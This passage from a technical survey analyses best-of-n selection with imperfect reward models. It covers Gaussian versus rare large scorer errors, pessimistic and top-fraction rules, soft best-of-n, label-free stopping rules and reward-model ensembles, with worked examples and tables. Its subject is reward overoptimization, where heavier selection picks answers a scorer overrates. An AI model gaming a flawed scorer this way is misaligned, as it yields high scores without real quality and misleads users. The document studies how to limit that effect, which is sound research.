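| Gumbel, accuracy varies | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Gaussian, accuracy varies | 79% | 80% | 81% |

The two shapes would be easy to tell apart if accuracy were the same on every prompt. When it varies, the Gaussian scorer has almost nothing left to gain on the prompts it handles well and improves very slowly on the others, so its success rate rises by only about 1 point between n = 64 and n = 256. For Tulu on MATH-500, the 95% interval for the change over the same range is −2.2 to +1.2 points, which is compatible with either shape.

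The difference is smaller still on real problem sets, because they include problems where a model's answers are all right or all wrong. Selection can't affect the result on those problems, so they reduce any growth in the average. In PPE the curves stop at n = 32, before much of the difference could appear.

The average success rates from the pools of 10,000 answers don't settle the question either. Success was still rising slowly at n = 8,192, as expected with Gaussian errors. But with small Gumbel errors, success also keeps rising at large n on problems where right answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is right, a draw of 32 contains a right answer only 3% of the time, so the success rate can't get near its ceiling until n is in the thousands.

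A more direct test would use the scores of wrong answers to a single problem. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each threshold. As the threshold rises, the curve keeps getting steeper if the errors are Gaussian, approaches a straight line if they are Gumbel, and flattens if they are heavy-tailed. The 32 answers per prompt are too few for this plot, but pools of 10,000 would be large enough to show the curve's shape down to about the top 0.1%.

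## Choosing the number of samples and the selection rule

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and a scorer gives every right answer a score of 1. It gives wrong answers a score of 0, except for a few, making up 1 in 400 of all answers, that it scores 1.01. This scorer correctly ranks 99.7% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer, and its errors have a standard deviation of only about 0.05.

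Best-of-n succeeds if the pool contains a right answer and no overrated one, which has probability 0.9975^n − 0.7975^n. The success rate peaks at 94% for n = 20, then falls to 37% at n = 400 and 8% at n = 1,000. A user who knew all this would stop at 20 samples or throw out any answer that scores 1.01. In practice, users know much less about their scorer, and the best rule depends on what they do know.

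### A guarantee from the mean squared error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that scores and qualities lie in a bounded range, taken here as 0 to 1, and that the scorer has a known mean squared error on the base model's answers. If the errors average zero, the mean squared error is σ². The error distribution can have any shape and can depend on the answer.

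Best-of-n can return answers with large errors more often than the base model does, but at most n times as often. If the base model produces an answer with probability q, a pool of n samples contains it with probability at most nq, so best-of-n returns it with at most that probability. The winner's mean squared error is therefore at most nσ², and the average size of its error is at most σ√n.

For right-or-wrong answers this leads to a simple bound. Suppose the pool contains a right answer but a wrong one wins. The winner's score is at least as high as the right answer's, so its error must exceed the right answer's error by at least 1. Both errors have an average size of at most σ√n, so if a share p of answers is right,

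failure rate ≤ (1 − p)^n + 2σ√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. In the example, the bound is lowest at n = 12, where it guarantees a success rate of 58%. The actual rate is 90%, and the bound is loose because it must hold for the worst possible arrangement of errors. With independent Gaussian errors of the same size, a wrong answer would essentially never outscore a right one.

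Huang and colleagues' general result compares best-of-n with any target distribution of answers that the user would like to match. It depends on coverage, C, which is the average over the target's answers of their probability under the target divided by their probability under the base model. If the target returns a random right answer, C is 1/p, or 5 in the example. A large C means that the base model rarely produces the answers the target favours. Up to a constant factor, and for large enough n, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

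C log(1/σ)/n + σ√n.

Ignoring logarithms, the best n is about (C/σ)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then about (Cσ²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of n gives best-of-n a better dependence on σ. They also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below √(Cσ²)/4. With C = 10 and σ = 0.01, and leaving out constants, (Cσ²)^(1/3) is 0.10 and √(Cσ²) is 0.03, so a better selection rule could exist.

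Best-of-n has much less room for improvement when answers are either right or wrong. The target then makes no answer more than 1/p times as likely as the base model does, and best-of-n with n near (1/p) log(1/σ) comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. The gap is larger when the target makes a few rare answers far more likely than the base model does.

### The pessimistic rule

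Huang and colleagues propose a rule with a separate parameter for caution, called τ here. It works as follows.

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which max(0, y − c)/τ averages 1 over the pool, where y is an answer's score.
3. Use max(0, y − c)/τ as the weight of an answer. Answers below the cut-off get zero, and the weight rises in a straight line above it.
4. Draw a second batch and accept each answer in turn with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random draw if the rule accepts none.

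The four answers about the salty sea, A to D, scored 0.75, 0.80, 0.67 and 0.71. With τ = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.687 and the weights are 1.27, 2.27, 0 and 0.47. Choosing in proportion to these weights returns B about 57% of the time, A 32% and D 12%. The expected quality is 0.76, compared with 0.70 for best-of-n, which always returns B on this unlucky draw.

These weights maximise the average score minus τ times the chi-squared divergence from the base model, a measure that penalises large increases in an answer's probability. No weight can be much above 1/τ, so drawing more samples can't concentrate the output on a few rare, overrated answers the way it can with best-of-n.

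Exponential weights don't have this advantage. At τ = 0.05, the largest linear weight is about 20, so the accept-or-reject step needs a few dozen draws, whereas the largest exponential weight, exp(1/τ), is about 485 million.

Up to a constant, the pessimistic rule's shortfall is at most σ√C + τC + σ²/τ. Choosing τ = σ/√C makes all three terms equal to σ√C, which matches the lower limit on any rule's shortfall. This takes about √C/σ samples, ignoring logarithms, and the guarantee still holds with more. But the user needs some idea of σ and C to choose τ well.

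Huang and colleagues tested the rule on school maths (GSM8K), the maths and chemistry parts of a general-knowledge exam (MMLU), and competition maths (MATH). The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the small language model Phi-3-Mini, with n = 8,192 for best-of-n and the best τ for the pessimistic rule.

| Scorer | GSM8K: pessimistic | GSM8K: best-of-n | MMLU: pessimistic | MMLU: best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-n |
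|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | 5.6 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Armo, 7B | 12.4 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

The only clear difference is for OASST on GSM8K. The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two tasks, so the remaining gaps could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned τ but kept n fixed at 8,192.

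### A simpler rule that also stops getting worse

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, respond that in these experiments best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly either outperformed the pessimistic rule or matched it with fewer samples. They also object to measuring the scorer by mean squared error, because doubling every score changes the error but not which answer wins.

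Best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the result is measured by its win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a random answer from the base model. The scorer's error here is how often it disagrees with true quality about which of two answers is better. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare answers of very high quality, and missing those hardly affects a win rate.

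Best-of-n can still get worse at large n by this measure, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that doesn't. It draws n answers, keeps the top n/m by score (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. No answer becomes more than about m times as likely as under the base model, however large n is. In the example at the start of this section, with m = 5, the success rate approaches 98.8% as n grows, because the top fifth contains 79 right answers for every overrated one.

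As n grows, this variant's gain approaches the average of the calibration curve over the top 1/m of scores, minus μ. For n = 32 and m = 8, the gain is exactly the tail excess that Gui and colleagues measured on the PPE benchmark. The tail excess was negative for six combinations of reward model and task. In those cases the scorer was wrong about the top eighth as a whole, so limiting the selection pressure wouldn't have helped, and the variant would have done worse than random selection.

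### When adding randomness helps

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study soft best-of-n, which weights each answer by exp(y/λ), with an imperfect scorer. In the 2025 workshop version, Aminian and colleagues prove that as n grows, the rule's shortfall from always returning the best answer is at most

√E(λ) · (√C_f + √C_y) + λ log C_f.

C_f is one over the probability that the base model produces an answer of the highest quality, and C_y is one over the probability that it produces an answer with the highest score. E(λ) is λ times the log of the average of exp(ε²/λ). It is close to the mean squared error when the temperature λ is high, and rises to the largest squared error on any answer as λ falls to zero.

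Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the last term, because the rule picks high scores more reliably, but raises the first, because rare large errors matter more. For ordinary best-of-n, the last term disappears and the first depends only on the worst error. If a scorer is usually accurate but has a few huge errors, the bound is lower for some positive λ than for λ = 0.

The bound doesn't help us choose λ in the example. E(λ) ranges from 0.0026 to 1.02, and the bound is always at least 2.7, even though the shortfall can't exceed 1. The bound also changes if we rescale the scores. The 2026 version avoids this by first converting both scores and qualities to ranks.

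Aminian and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n on answers from a 1-billion-parameter language model, treating another language model's judgement as true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the fall.

**Gaussian errors.** Randomness can't help if the errors are Gaussian and independent of quality. At a given score y, the share of answers with quality f is proportional to their share in the base distribution times exp(−(y − f)²/(2σ²)). The slope of the log of this factor in y is (f − y)/σ², so a higher score shifts weight towards better answers. Averaging over f gives the formula that Gui and colleagues use:

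slope of E[f | y] = Var(f | y)/σ².

A variance is never negative, so expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. The top-scoring answer therefore has the highest expected quality of the n answers. A rule that chooses among them at random gets a weighted average of their expected qualities, which can't exceed the highest, so no other rule based on the scores gives a higher expected quality at the same n.

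Adding randomness to the selection can roughly halve the gain in this case. With σ = s and n = 16, best-of-n gains 1.25s, while soft best-of-n with λ equal to the standard deviation of the scores gains only about 0.6s.

Randomness can help only if expected quality falls as the score rises over some range. Even then, a user who knew the calibration curve would do at least as well by always returning the answer with the highest expected quality. Randomness is useful for users who suspect that the curve turns down but don't know where.

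The table compares the rules on three scorers when 20% of the answers are right. The first is the scorer from the start of this section. The second gives the same overrated answers a score of 2. The third has independent Gaussian errors with σ = 0.5. The figures are the limits as n grows, except those for best-of-20.

| Rule | Overrated answers score 1.01 | Overrated answers score 2 | Gaussian errors |
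|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| Best-of-n | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.1 | 98.6% | 0.4% | Nearly 100% |
| Pessimistic rule, τ = 0.1 | 98.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Random choice from the top fifth | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71% |

Soft best-of-n works well when the overrated answers score only slightly higher than the right ones. When the overrated answers score 2, the exponential weights favour them so strongly that even the best temperature, about 0.35, gives only 69%. The more cautious rules work well in both cases but perform much worse when the errors are Gaussian.

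The Gaussian scorer has by far the largest mean squared error of the three, but it is the only one with which ordinary best-of-n keeps improving. A user therefore can't choose a selection rule from the mean squared error alone.

### Choosing a limit from labelled answers

A user who has some answers with known quality can estimate the calibration curve and choose n from it. HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses validation data of this kind to tune how strongly to select. For best-of-n, the best n is where the slope of V(n) is zero. Differentiating the integral for V(n) gives the condition

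∫ Q(u) u^(n−1) (1 + n log u) du = 0.

If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, this has at most one solution. For the scorer with one overrated answer in 400, the solution is n = 20. Finding it requires enough labelled answers to include some overrated ones. A sample of 400 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimated curve would then never fall.

Gui and colleagues tested a cap that changes n only when there is evidence of a problem. If the tail excess on one half of the prompts was negative, they set n to the value that did best on that half. Otherwise, they left n at 32. The table shows the gains on the other half.

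| Rule | Average gain over best-of-32, all 65 combinations | Average gain, the six with negative tail excess |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | 0.0085 (0.0019 to 0.0168) | 0.0924 |
| Soft selection by rank | 0.0068 (−0.0003 to 0.0156) | 0.0916 |

The cap gained 0.0924, or about 9 percentage points, on six of the 65 combinations. Those six account for the whole average gain of 0.0085, so the cap changed almost nothing on the other 59. By the same arithmetic, soft selection lost about 0.2 points on those 59, where most scorers had no problem to fix. The difference between the two overall averages is small enough to be chance.

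### Choosing a rule from the scores alone

Labels are often unavailable when a system is running. Best-of-Tails (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses only the scores. It uses the Hill estimator to estimate how heavy their upper tail is. The estimator divides each of the top scores by a threshold score just below them, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If a tail falls off like x^(−ν), the average is close to 1/ν. Best-of-Tails selects aggressively when the tail is light and more cautiously when it is heavy.

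A heavy tail of scores can consist of right answers, in which case this approach is too cautious and loses the gain. Best-of-n can also fail at large n when the scores have no heavy tail, as in the example with scores of 0, 1 and 1.01. On PPE, the spread of the top scores predicted no better than chance where a limit would help. Gui and colleagues couldn't test Best-of-Tails or the pessimistic rule on the PPE answers, because the data lacked some of the information the two methods need.

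Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that also needs no labels. As the scores come in, the rule fits a mixture of two Gaussians to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the distribution of right answers' scores. If the other Gaussian has the larger spread, the rule calculates the turning scale n* from the two means and spreads. It stops once it has drawn at least n* answers, but never before 32, and returns the highest-scoring answer.

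They tested it on scores from RAMO 8B, the reward model for which quality fell most often. On the problems where more samples eventually made results worse, the rule had a higher success rate than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on the other problems.

The minimum of 32 means the method can't help when the best n is smaller. On PPE's Python programs, for example, Eurus did best at n = 2, and Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron did best at n = 1. The estimate of n* can also be far above the best n. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, the fit will still label some of them as right.

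### Averaging several scorers

Instead of changing the selection rule, a user can reduce the noise by averaging the scores of several reward models. Suppose k scorers have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum is k variances of σ² plus k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(r + (1 − r)/k).

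As k grows, the second part of the variance approaches zero and rσ² remains. The average is as accurate as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent scorers, and this number never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.6, the average of even a thousand scorers is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

If quality and errors are Gaussian and σ = s, the gains for best-of-16, in units of s, are as follows.

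| Correlation of errors | 1 scorer | 4 scorers | 16 scorers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.40 |

Averaging can help even more when errors are rare and large. If four scorers each overrate one answer in 400 by 1.01, and no two overrate the same answer, the overrated answers' average score is about 0.25, far below the right answers' score of 1. But if all four overrate the same answers, averaging doesn't lower those answers' scores.

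Two 2023 papers had already found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization: *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, and *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues. The second also found that ensembles don't eliminate it. Shared errors would explain why some overoptimization remains, because averaging removes only the part of the error on which the scorers differ.

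More recent results suggest that shared errors are common. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges were equally lenient and erred independently, each would have to accept about 61% of wrong answers to produce this result.

The relevant correlation is between the scorers' errors, and measuring it requires answers whose true quality is known, since two scorers can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. If their errors have mean zero, variance σ² and correlation r, the average squared difference between their scores is 2(1 − r)σ². The shared part of the errors cancels in this difference, so scorers that agree closely on an answer may all be overrating it.
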